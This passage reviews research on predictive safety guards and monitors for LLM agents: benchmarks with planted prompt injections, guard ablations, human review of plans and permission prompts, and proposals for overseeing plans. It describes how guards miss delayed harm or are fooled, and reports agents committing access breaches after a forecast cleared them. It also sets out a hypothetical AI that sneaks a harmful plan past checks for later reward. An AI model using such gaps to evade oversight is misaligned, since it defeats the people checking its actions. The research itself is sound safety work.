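Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the agent's base model and Qwen3-Max as the world model. In WASP, an attacker has planted instructions on GitHub or Reddit pages, either as plain text or in a link. OS-Harm contains ordinary computer tasks, some with planted instructions and some that may lead the agent to take a harmful shortcut. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent followed the safety policies and the percentage it completed.

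| Setting | Obeyed, no guard | Obeyed, SafePred | Completed, no guard | Completed, SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WASP, all tasks** | 54.8 | 97.6 | 63.1 | 97.6 |
| GitHub, plain text | 57.1 | 100 | 57.1 | 100 |
| GitHub, link | 38.1 | 95.2 | 28.6 | 90.5 |
| Reddit, plain text | 66.7 | 100 | 90.5 | 100 |
| Reddit, link | 57.1 | 95.2 | 76.2 | 100 |
| **OS-Harm, all tasks** | 87.0 | 99.0 | 22.0 | 35.0 |
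| Chrome | 100 | 100 | 36.4 | 90.9 |
| Spreadsheets | 100 | 100 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| Slides | 100 | 100 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Text documents | 72.7 | 90.9 | 9.1 | 36.4 |
| Several programs | 89.5 | 100 | 26.3 | 21.1 |
| Operating system | 83.3 | 100 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Email | 63.6 | 100 | 27.3 | 45.5 |
| Code editor | 90.6 | 100 | 21.9 | 21.9 |

HarmonyGuard, a guard that also advises the agent but does not look ahead, came closest. With it, the agent obeyed the policies in 92.9% of tasks on WASP and 93% on OS-Harm. The agent completed 76.2% of tasks on WASP and 24% on OS-Harm.

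These results are good, but they mostly concern immediate danger. Chen and colleagues class all planted instructions as short-term risks, so the whole of WASP tests short-term risks. They picked out 44 OS-Harm tasks to test delayed harm. The agent obeyed the policies in 41 of them with no guard and in all 44 with SafePred. It also obeyed them in all 44 with a plain safety prompt, but then completed only one task. The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on these tasks as 35%, but that is the figure for all of OS-Harm. The other results imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred, or 25%, compared with 10 with no guard. Three more safe tasks and one more completed task are weak evidence for a system designed to foresee delayed harm. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks concentrate on immediate violations.

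The forecasts also made little difference to how well SafePred labeled individual actions as safe or unsafe. It was right 90.6% of the time on recorded WASP runs, compared with 89.5% for HarmonyGuard and 89.4% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a model that only classifies text against a policy. Some of SafePred's advantage in the full tests probably comes from helping the agent find another way after detecting a problem.

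The policies in these tests came from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so the world model was checking for the same things as the evaluators. An operator would have to write an equally good list of policies to expect similar results. On OS-Harm, SafePred nearly doubled token use, from about 133,000 to 248,000 per task, and roughly tripled the running time, though HarmonyGuard was just as slow. Chen and colleagues also trained a much smaller world model to imitate the large ones. With it, the agent followed the policies in 94% of OS-Harm tasks and completed 23%. But the training examples also came from OS-Harm, so the result doesn't show how well the small model would work on unfamiliar tasks.

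### Guards that predict less

A guard that writes several paragraphs before every click will often be too slow. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) predicts consequences without generating text. It compresses the agent's history into a fixed-length list of numbers, much as latent shielding does for games, and predicts how the proposed action will change that list. It then computes two scores from the predicted state. One estimates whether the action itself will cause harm. The other, called prefix risk, estimates whether the agent is on its way to causing harm later.

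The second score lets DreamGuard look further ahead than the single state it predicts. During training, a step that comes d steps before the first harmful one gets the target value

exp(−(d − 1)/ρ), for d from 1 to K

where ρ controls how fast the value falls and K is the furthest distance that counts. If ρ = 2, for instance, the targets for the three steps before the harm are 1, 0.61 and 0.37, counting backwards. The guard thus learns what the run-up to harm looks like. One example is an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link to it. Each operation looks routine.

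DreamGuard blocks an action if the first score is too high, and holds it for more cautious handling if a combination of both scores is too high. To set the threshold for the combined score, Lin and colleagues take runs known to be safe and record the highest combined score in each. With 99 such runs and a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th-lowest of these maximum scores. A new safe run from the same source then has about a 10% chance of setting off an alarm. This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed harm, which a soundness guarantee would rule out.

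It also depends on the new runs resembling the old ones. Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated the guard on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, then used the same thresholds on three others.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift (held-out runs) | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

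On SafetyDrift, the guard intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, with an average lead of 3.6 steps. On ASSE-Security, which contains more immediate hazards, it did so in only 34.8% of unsafe runs. The SafetyDrift result is the best but also the least certain, because its percentages are consistent with a test set of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs.

Predicting the next state seems to help. When Lin and colleagues had DreamGuard score the current state instead, it flagged about as many unsafe runs on ASSE-Security, but its false alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 25.4%. DreamGuard took 25 milliseconds per decision on average. In a live test with an agent based on GPT-5.1, it had a safety rate of 72.9% and preserved 90.4% of the agent's usefulness, the best balance among the guards compared.

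Lin and colleagues also ran SafePred on the four benchmarks. It flagged between 14.7% and 37.5% of unsafe runs and took 7 to 19 seconds per decision. Its developers, Chen and colleagues, report much higher figures of 97.6% and 99%, but they counted tasks in which the agent obeyed the policies, which an agent can do without any help from the guard. SafePred also depends heavily on its list of policies, which Lin and colleagues, as competitors, may not have tuned as carefully. Even so, the gap suggests that SafePred's success on two benchmarks doesn't carry over easily to others.

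*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses predictions to decide which tools an agent may use. Its guard runs on a server that supplies tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. When the agent calls a tool, the guard predicts the resulting state and classifies it as safe, unsafe or critical. In a critical state, nothing has gone wrong yet, but at least one tool could cause a disaster. The guard blocks calls that lead to an unsafe state. For other calls, it works out which tools would be dangerous in the resulting state and hides them from the agent at the next step.

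Suppose an agent needs to open a network connection and has just obtained administrator rights. It could switch off the firewall, but if the guard hides that tool, the agent may configure a single port instead. A guard for the disk-cleaning agent could allow it to delete the thesis and then hide the command that erases the backup drive. The look-ahead covers about two actions, the proposed one and the one chosen after it.

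Wang and colleagues count a state as unsafe if it is already a failure, or if it is a dead end, where every available tool is certain to lead to an unsafe state. They argue that in any other state, at least one tool carries no risk of entering the unsafe set. This is true if every tool has only one possible outcome, but it can be false when tools have several. If each tool has a 10% chance of causing a failure, for example, the state isn't unsafe by their definition, because failure isn't certain, but every tool carries risk. A filter that allowed only zero-risk tools would hide them all and leave the agent unable to act.

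Wang and colleagues trained the guard to predict the next state, then to identify dangerous tools. They report that it reduced risk on three benchmarks while preserving the agent's usefulness. The approach is appealing because an agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have, and the guard doesn't have to interrupt the agent's work. However, the guard still has to predict correctly which tools will be dangerous.

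*JANUS* (2026) describes a guard that jointly learns to identify risks in what an agent is doing now and to anticipate unsafe outcomes later in an unfinished run. Language models simulate the training runs by inventing instructions and tools, acting them out and discarding unsuitable examples. The risks can come from the user, the environment or the agent. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, add that training rewards JANUS's forecasts according to how much they improve the final safety judgement. Zhao and colleagues also describe SeerGuard (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which protects agents that operate a mobile phone. It screens the user's instruction first, then predicts what the next screen will mean and assesses the risk of each action.

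The five guards differ mainly in what they predict and how they use it:

| Guard | What it predicts | How far ahead | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePred | The next screen and later effects, in words | No fixed limit | Blocks the action and advises the agent |
| DreamGuard | A numerical summary of the next state | One state, plus a score for harm up to K steps away | Holds or blocks the action |
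| SafeMCP | The next state and the tools that would be dangerous in it | About two actions | Hides tools or blocks the action |
| JANUS | Current risks and later unsafe outcomes | The rest of the run | Judges whether the run is safe |
| SeerGuard | The meaning of the next screen | One screen | Screens the instruction and each action |

### Harm from acceptable parts

Steps that are each acceptable can cause harm in combination, and a guard can check for this before the agent chooses any action. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* describes RuleGraph, a system that splits a user's instruction into parts and has a language model judge each part in the context of the whole. If some parts are harmful only together, the judge removes the smallest set whose removal makes the rest safe. If it can't identify that set, it removes every part of the combination.

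If a user tells an agent to "delete the thesis from the disk and erase the backup drive", dropping either request would save the thesis. The rule is to drop the smallest set of requests, but here two sets are equally small, so the language model has to estimate which request matters more to the user.

RuleGraph turns the remaining parts into a goal and checks whether reaching it would itself be harmful. It then writes one plan for each relevant safety rule and merges these plans in stages. A language model judges each new plan against all the rules that plan must satisfy. The judge never receives the planner's explanation of why a plan is safe, so a persuasive argument can't influence the verdict. Each round of merging may need several attempts, so an instruction that involves many rules could take a lot of computation.

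The main test used 97 long household instructions, most of which combined legitimate requests with one harmful one. RuleGraph never carried out the harmful part, and it handled 83.5% of the instructions completely correctly. RoboGuard let 9.3% of the attacks through and SafePlan, another guard for robots, let 5.2% through. Both handled fewer than 20% of the instructions correctly, but they accept or reject an instruction as a whole, so they were unlikely to score well on a test that mostly requires carrying out only part of each instruction. RuleGraph also completed all 40 instructions in a harmless set. When the researchers replaced the separate plans with a single plan that had to satisfy every rule at once, 2.1% of attacks succeeded and correct results fell to 67%.

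Zero successful attacks in 97 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 3%. The judge is still a language model with no action model, so it will miss any combination whose danger it doesn't recognise.

### Does a forecast make the agent safer?

Zhao and colleagues set out to test whether predictions are responsible for the improvements that developers report. They compared three arrangements:

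- **No prediction:** the agent acts on its own judgement.
- **Optional prediction:** the agent can ask a world model about an action, then do as it likes.
- **Enforced gate:** the world model checks proposed actions, and the agent must revise any that it blocks. Each revision goes through the check again.

The world model predicted the next change and summarised later risks, following SafePred's method. In the main comparison, the same language model acted as both agent and world model. Any permissions and restrictions built into the environment applied in all three arrangements.

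The first environment, HarnessAudit, consists of digital office work with rules about which tools, files and information an agent may use. Its safety-adherence score runs from 0 to 100 and falls with each violation. A second score measures how much of the task the agent completed. The other environment, IS-Bench, consists of simulated household tasks. Its "confirmed safe success" score is the percentage of tasks that the agent completed and that passed the safety checks. Each cell shows the results with no prediction, optional prediction and the gate, in that order.

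| Model | Office: safety adherence | Office: completion | Household: confirmed safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 73.4 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 84.4 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 24.2 → 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 70.1 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 20.0 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 62.5 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 84.2 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 28.9 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 75.1 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 83.3 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 22.0 → 26.0 |

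In office work, the gate improved safety adherence for all four models. GPT-5.6-Terra gained 5.78 points, but its completion score fell by 4.66. In household tasks, the gate increased confirmed safe success only for Gemini. GPT-5.6-Terra did slightly better with the gate if tasks whose safety could not be established are excluded, but its share of failed actions rose from 6% to 13%.

Small differences in the table may be noise. Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen with two other models as its world model and measured a new baseline each time. Without predictions, Qwen's safety adherence was 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points in office work is therefore not much larger than the variation between runs, while the gains of 8 and 10 points for Qwen and GLM are probably real. With the other world models too, optional forecasts lowered Qwen's adherence and the gate raised it.

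The gate increased average token use to 6.31 times the baseline in office work, or about 850,000 tokens per task, and to 3.15 times the baseline in household tasks. These totals include the tokens used by the world model and for the agent's revisions.

Optional forecasts had little effect, partly because agents seldom asked for them. The four models consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of office tasks and at most 16% of household tasks, where GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted it. After consulting it in office tasks, agents usually changed their next action, but they replaced an unsafe action with a safe one in no more than 20% of cases. Zhao and colleagues cite a similar finding from *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026), in which agents rarely called on a world model, sometimes misread its predictions, and didn't consistently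 improve even when they had to run a simulation.

Some agents treated a forecast as permission to act. In one office task, the agent drafted a compliance report and asked the world model what would happen if it filed it. The world model forecast zero risk, and the agent filed the report as planned, but the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule. In other tasks, the agents foresaw danger without help. One switched off an electric fan before cleaning it because it had already considered the risk of a shock. When an agent already anticipates such risks, a forecast from the same language model may add very little.

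### Weaker warnings further ahead

Zhao and colleagues tested the forecasts separately by giving seven models the first part of a recorded run and asking whether a particular later action would break a safety rule. The horizon was up to six actions for office tasks and three for household tasks, counting the proposed action as the first.

The most useful measure here is recall, the share of risky actions that a model flags. Overall accuracy can hide poor recall. If 5 of 100 actions are risky, a model that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but flags none of the risky ones. Several models in the study kept fairly high accuracy at longer horizons, but their recall dropped sharply after the first action. They also became worse at identifying which rule an action would break. The decline wasn't steady, and Qwen-AgentWorld kept fairly stable recall when it judged the later action directly.

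Accumulated error is one likely cause of the low recall, but the test is also stricter than a safety guard needs. Each label applies to one exact action, so a model that correctly predicts a privacy breach but expects it one action too early gets no credit and may be marked wrong at both steps. The model must also guess what the agent will choose to do, since the recorded run is only one of many possible continuations. A guard that checks whether harm is reachable wouldn't need to guess this. The low recall therefore shows that models are poor at forecasting a particular agent's future violations, but it doesn't measure how well they predict the effects of a given sequence of actions.

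The results give some support to SafePred's decision not to simulate each step. With the full safety rules and a horizon of six actions in office work, Qwen3.5-27B had higher overall accuracy but lower recall when it simulated each step than when it judged directly. But the better method varied with the model and the horizon, so an operator would have to test both.

### Blocking without foresight

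The most revealing test altered the forecasts after the world model had made them. In one condition, Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanation with unrelated text and removed the advice, but left the safe-or-risky verdict alone. In another, they reversed the verdict, so the gate blocked what the world model had judged safe and allowed what it had judged risky. They also replaced the forecast with the result of a dry run. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B in office work:

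| What the gate used | Safety adherence | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast and no gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Normal verdict, unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed verdict | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of a dry run | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The reversed forecasts gave the best safety score because the agent could hardly do anything. With Gemini, they produced a perfect safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7. Most actions in an office task are harmless, so a guard that blocks harmless actions stops nearly all the work. It would let a risky action through, but the agent presumably seldom got far enough to attempt one. A high safety score may show only that the guard blocks many actions, as with the sound check that refuses every action.

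The normal forecasts must contain some information, though. With them, Qwen's adherence rose by 8 points while its completion score fell by only about 1. A gate whose verdicts were unrelated to danger would be unlikely to block so selectively. The best way to measure this would be to compare the normal gate with one that blocks the same number of actions at random, but the study has no such condition.

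When Zhao and colleagues gave the agent unrelated explanations, the gate still had its original verdicts, and a verdict is itself a prediction. This makes the result weaker evidence for their view that safety gains can persist without meaningful predictions. The agent lost the reason for each block and the advice on what to do instead, and it stayed about as safe but completed fewer tasks. Chen and colleagues found something similar when they removed the advice from SafePred. On the tasks with delayed risks, the agent still obeyed every policy but completed only 15.9% of the tasks. The verdict seems to provide most of the safety, while the explanation helps the agent complete its tasks. This pattern did not hold for Gemini, whose safety and completion scores both fell with unrelated explanations.

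The dry runs show how much a perfect one-step forecast might help. Gemini's safety adherence rose from 72.2 with normal forecasts to 82.4 with dry runs, and its completion rose slightly. For Qwen and GLM, adherence was about the same as with normal forecasts. Gemini still committed some violations, because an accurate forecast of one action doesn't stop the agent from doing something unsafe later.

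One household task shows how a correct warning can fail to prevent harm. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug that stood next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the world model's output included advice to switch the strip off first. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow it. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model estimated the risk at 0.45, with the explanation that careful pouring would make the hazard manageable. This was below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the gate let the action through, although the strip was still live. A logic checker with the rule "never pour water next to a live power strip" would have blocked the action both times.

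Several differences between the tests may explain why these findings differ from the developers' results. SafePred's tests used GPT-4o, an older model that followed the policies in barely half of the WASP tasks without a guard, which left plenty of room for improvement. Many of its failures came from instructions that an attacker had planted on the page, which a second reader can often spot without predicting much. The newer agents in Zhao and colleagues' study faced subtler rules about access and information, and some already thought ahead. SafePred also revises the agent's whole plan when it finds a risk, while the study used a simpler gate to isolate the effect of the forecasts.

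Zhao and colleagues didn't test DreamGuard, SafeMCP or JANUS, whose developers trained them specifically to recognise danger. Such training might improve recall at longer horizons, and DreamGuard's early warnings on SafetyDrift are encouraging. But DreamGuard warned early much less often on ASSE-Security, a benchmark it hadn't been trained on.

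## What human overseers can read in the result

Guards often pass a case to a person when a language model's forecast raises doubt or a solver runs out of time. How much that person can check depends on the form of the guard's output.

### The same danger in five forms

If the disk-cleaning agent again planned to mount the backup drive, erase it and delete the thesis, each type of check would report the danger differently.

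| Type of check | Report |
|---|---|
| Plan validator | Step 3, "delete the thesis", breaks the rule "on disk or backed up". |
| Planning graph | Fact layer 2 contains "gone" and "unbacked", with no mutex between them. |
| Logic solver | Mount (drive mounted), erase (thesis unbacked), delete (thesis gone and unbacked). |
| Markov chain | The chance of losing the thesis within three steps is 4.2%. |
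| Language model | "Erasing the drive removes the only backup. Deleting the thesis after that would destroy the last copy." |

The last report is an invented example, since a language model could word it in many ways. The reports don't all describe the same thing. The validator checks the plan that the agent wrote, while the planning graph and the solver cover everything the agent could do. The probability depends on the agent's past behavior, not on the plan.

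| Output | What a reader can verify unaided | How it grows with the horizon | What "safe" shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken rule at a named step | All of it, by following the plan to that step | One line, plus the plan itself | This plan breaks no rule if the agent follows it |
| Planning graph | Any single entry or mutex, but the whole graph only in a tiny world | One layer per step until it levels off | No sequence within k steps causes the harm |
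| Counterexample trace | Every step | One state per step | No sequence within k steps causes the harm, but there is no trace to read |
| Probability | The arithmetic in a tiny model, but not the frequencies behind it | Always one number | The estimated risk is below the limit |
| Written rationale | Whether the argument makes sense, and any facts the reader can look up | No fixed relation | The language model didn't identify a danger |

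Every "safe" verdict also depends on the model behind it being right.

The trace is the most useful result to a sceptical reader, because anyone with the table of the agent's four actions can confirm in a minute that each step is possible and that the last one destroys the only copy. The planning graph is less convincing, because its output looks the same in a false alarm, such as the one about three database replicas that could never all go offline. A reader who doubts the 4.2% would need the agent's logs to check it. The written rationale is the easiest to read, but the reader can't tell what it leaves out.

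A full trace lists every fact at the start and after each step, so a world with 61 facts and a ten-step horizon needs 671 values, most of which never change. In the thesis example, the full trace has twelve values, but only three changes matter: the drive becomes mounted, the backup disappears and the thesis leaves the disk.

### Why "safe" is harder to check than "unsafe"

A reader can confirm a harmful trace without trusting the program that found it, but a "safe" verdict covers every sequence of actions the agent could carry out. A reader could check the disk-cleaning agent two steps ahead, since there are only five sequences of two actions. There are 12,550 sequences of ten actions, which would take about 35 hours to read at ten seconds each. If an agent had twenty actions available at every step, reading all 3.2 million five-action sequences at that speed would take about a year without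 breaks. The solver may be able to output a proof, but the proof can also be far too long to read.

Sometimes a short argument can replace the list. For the agent that isn't allowed to mount the drive, a reader can easily check the invariant "the drive is unmounted and the thesis has a backup" against the three remaining actions. But many safe systems have no invariant this simple.

When the check finds no counterexample, the reader has to trust the search or a second program that checks its proof. The reader can examine only the inputs, which are the action model and the safety rule. Both are usually short enough to read, so it matters whether people can tell if a rule prevents harm.

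Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL* with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems). Each participant judged 30 sets of rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team had to avoid the red agents, reach a flag and bring it home. A set of rules was valid only if every plan that obeyed it would win. Participants could answer that a set was valid, that no plan could obey it, or that it allowed a losing plan.

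Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half the rule sets were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer. They were right more often than not on valid rules (Cohen's d = 0.82, a large effect), but mostly wrong on rules that allowed a loss (d = −1.12). Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped without considering all the others.

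Translating the rules into English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English. Participants familiar with formal methods scored slightly higher (the rank correlation between familiarity and score was 0.28), but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. The task was new to everyone, and participants had to judge whether the team would win as well as whether it would stay safe, so professional safety engineers might do better. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers claiming that such rules were easy for people to interpret, but none had tested the claim on anyone except the people who wrote it.

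People did better in an earlier experiment by Greenman and colleagues, in which participants judged whether one trace obeyed a rule. This fits the idea that single examples are easier to judge than claims about all possible plans. However, those participants had training in logic and chose between two answers instead of three, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

### Explaining the danger

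A trace shows how harm would occur, but it doesn't explain why the plan is wrong or what the agent could do instead. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, describe a program that produces such explanations from an action model. The designer gives each action and fact a moral value, which can be positive, negative or zero. The program can then judge a plan by any of three principles:

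- **Deontology:** the plan contains no action that is bad in itself.
- **Utilitarianism:** no state the robot could reach is better than the one in which the plan ends.
- **Do no harm:** the plan doesn't cause any bad fact that is true at the end.

Suppose losing the thesis is a bad fact, but none of the disk-cleaning agent's actions is bad in itself. Deontology then permits the plan "mount, erase, delete". The do-no-harm principle forbids it because the plan causes the loss. Utilitarianism also forbids it because the agent could free the space and keep the backup.

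To explain a verdict, the program looks for the smallest sets of facts that are enough to make the plan impermissible. If a plan contains two bad actions, either one is enough to reject it. But removing only one wouldn't make the plan acceptable, so the program can also list everything the user would need to change.

The user can also ask why the robot chose one action over another. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever, which diverts it towards one person. A robot that follows the do-no-harm principle recommends leaving the lever alone. If the user asks why it didn't recommend pulling the lever, the program adds "pull the lever" as a requirement and searches for a plan that also satisfies the principle. There isn't one, so it drops the principle, finds a plan that pulls the lever, and explains that this plan is impermissible because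 it causes one person's death. The user can then repeat the question with a different principle.

For the disk-cleaning agent, the user might ask, "Why archive the thesis again before deleting it?" The program would find the plan without the archiving step and show that it loses the thesis. The user would get a counterexample trace and a safe plan to compare it with.

Krarup and colleagues recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245, excluding those who finished suspiciously fast or very slowly. Each participant read a robot's judgement of the trolley problem, with an explanation based on one of the three principles. They then predicted how the same robot would judge a different case, in which the only way to save five people is to push a man off a bridge.

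The explanations influenced the predictions. People who read the utilitarian explanation thought the robot was more likely to approve of pushing the man than people who read either of the others. The test gave F(6, 944) = 33.452, which corresponds to about 18% of the variation left after accounting for other factors. The analysis seems to treat each person's four ratings as independent, so the result may be less certain than it looks. Explanations that also mentioned the alternative action weren't significantly better than those that didn't.

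This shows that people can learn a simple principle from one or two sentences and apply it elsewhere, but not that they can spot a dangerous plan, because the robot's verdict was always correct under its principle and each dilemma involved a single action. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that longer sequences of actions with more complicated consequences may need different explanations.

Engineers have a similar problem with the raw output of model checkers. *A User-Study Protocol for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2021) describes counterexamples as "lengthy and cryptic", and finding a fault from one as slow and error-prone, especially for non-experts. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues tested a possible remedy at Bosch, the German engineering company. Their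 tool names the faulty component and the conflicting requirements, then highlights the relevant states and variables in the counterexample.

In a survey of 41 Bosch automotive engineers, participants reported that formal notation was hard to understand and conflicting requirements were hard to find. Another 13 participants, all familiar with formal methods, then compared the raw output with the explained version. Most found the explained version better and quicker to understand. But the experiment had no control group and relied on participants' opinions of a tool the researchers had developed themselves. These participants may well have been right, since picking out the few relevant values in a long trace is tedious. A stronger test would measure how many faults people find with and without the explanation, and how often they look in the wrong place because of a misleading highlight.

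### Reviewing an agent's plan

Most people who oversee an AI agent are much more likely to see a numbered plan in ordinary language than a formal counterexample. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The agent first wrote a plan and then converted each step into an action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

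After the planning stage, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the person trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. The table shows the share of correct answers in the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, and the average quality of the plans with and without editing, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Task | Agent's plan | Judged it correctly | Quality, unedited | Quality, edited |
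|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11–20% | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 11–21% | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 |
| Set an alarm | Good | 94–97% | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 |
| Book flights | Good | 84–87% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 |
| Plan a trip | Good | 81% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 |

Participants trusted nearly every plan, good or bad. They were right about half the time, the same as if they had trusted all six plans. Being able to edit the plan didn't improve their judgement. Editing improved the plan significantly in one task but made it significantly worse in four, including all three where the original plan was good.

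Some of the flaws were easy to miss. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped a transaction. A tutorial had explained the format, but the plan would look sensible to anyone who had forgotten that detail. Participants also stood to lose only a bonus of a few pence, and people might read more carefully with their own money at stake. But these flaws were accidental, and an agent that wanted to mislead people could presumably write a more convincing plan than GPT-3.5-turbo did by mistake.

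### Approving one action at a time

Coding agents often ask for permission before each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and warns of "approval fatigue", where people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

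If 97% of commands are harmless, a careful user should approve about 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether users notice the dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. During each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which a language model checks commands for the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

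Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Adding the testers' review to the automated check would therefore have helped very little, and less than the averages suggest.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after more than 50 prompts. Fatigue may explain the drop, but the figures don't show how much any one person's attention declined, because people who get through more than 50 prompts may also be faster and less careful from the start.

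The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to worry about lost files. Anthropic also published the results to support making auto mode the default. Its data from real use point in the same direction but are weaker evidence, because users choose their own mode and the two groups may differ in other ways. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

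Plans seem to get more attention than individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests. This gap doesn't establish that reviewing plans is safer than reviewing commands, because users also reject plans when they want a different feature or a simpler design. In He and colleagues' study, where the researchers knew which plans were flawed, people accepted most of the flawed ones.

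### Two proposals for overseeing plans

*Suggestion for safe AI structure (Curated Transparent Decisions)*, a 2023 post by Kane Gregory on the forum LessWrong, proposes training an AI to write out its reasoning as a graph of facts, inferences and suggested actions. Training would reward the AI only for accurate facts, sound logic and completeness. It wouldn't penalise the AI for suggesting something terrible, even killing everyone, if the reasoning was valid.

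Separate systems would then process the graph. One would add the expected consequences of each action and raise a warning if they were unknown. Another would check that each step follows logically, and a third would remove any harmful steps. A conventional program, not an AI, would carry out the remaining steps. The idea is that an AI has less reason to hide a bad plan if its reward doesn't depend on whether anyone approves it.

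Commenters raised several objections:

- The step that removes harmful actions assumes a system that can reliably recognise them. One commenter, noggin-scratcher, argued that building such a system is almost the whole problem.
- Formal logic may not help much with messy real-world decisions. Another commenter asked where the training data would come from and how anyone would verify the reasoning. The same person posted a critique by GPT-4, which warned that the graphs could become unmanageably large, or that the AI could learn to write graphs that are hard to analyse.
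- Raemon, a moderator, argued that an AI powerful enough to produce interesting new plans could develop dangerous goals as a side effect, and that one that does nothing useful would be "a very expensive rock".

Nathan Helm-Burger was more positive and suggested starting with a narrower system that people could still oversee safely.

Gregory also found a serious problem while replying to Raemon. An AI could accept a lower reward for one plan if that plan gained it resources that would bring higher rewards later, so it would have a reason to get a harmful plan past the checks. He considered also rewarding the AI for safer alternatives, but noted that it might write a safe-sounding plan that achieved the same dangerous result.

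Removing steps one at a time can also make the rest of a plan unsafe. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent's plan is "mount, erase, archive, delete", which keeps a copy of the thesis throughout. A checker might remove the archiving step because it copies private material to an external drive. The remaining plan, "mount, erase, delete", destroys the thesis. Any system that edits a plan this way would have to recheck the whole plan afterwards.

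Osogami (2025), in *Position*, proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take without human involvement. Some existing rules use training computation as a sign of how dangerous a model is. Osogami argues that this is a poor guide for agents that get much of their ability from reasoning during use. He thinks designers can exclude individually harmful actions, and that short combinations are probably low-risk, but that nobody can be confident about sequences of thousands or millions of optimised actions.

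The simplest version of the proposal limits how many actions an agent can take in a row. If experience shows that every sequence of T − 1 actions carries a very low risk, regulators would allow T. A person would then have to intervene, which would start a new sequence. Regulators could raise the limit slowly as evidence built up. When several agents work together, regulators could limit the size of the graph of their combined actions, though Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

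The main advantage is that regulators wouldn't need to observe the state of the world, which they can't fully do for an agent on the open internet. But the same action can be harmless in one state and disastrous in another. Deleting the thesis is fine if it has a backup, and the action sequence alone doesn't show whether it does. Osogami wants a permitted sequence to be acceptable from any starting state. Taken literally, that would rule out even a single deletion, because the file might be the last copy.

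A regulator who considers only the agent's usual starting state faces a different problem. Three of the disk-cleaning agent's 15 three-action sequences destroy the thesis, but all five of its two-action sequences are harmless, so the regulator could have perfect evidence for allowing three actions. Osogami is concerned with human extinction and global catastrophes, not lost files, and those risks may build up more gradually, though nothing guarantees that they do.

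He describes the length limit as a baseline for further research and says it is neither new nor sufficient. He also leaves open what should count as one action, which matters a great deal for an agent that can put a thousand operations into a script and run it with a single command.

### Persuasion and departures from the plan

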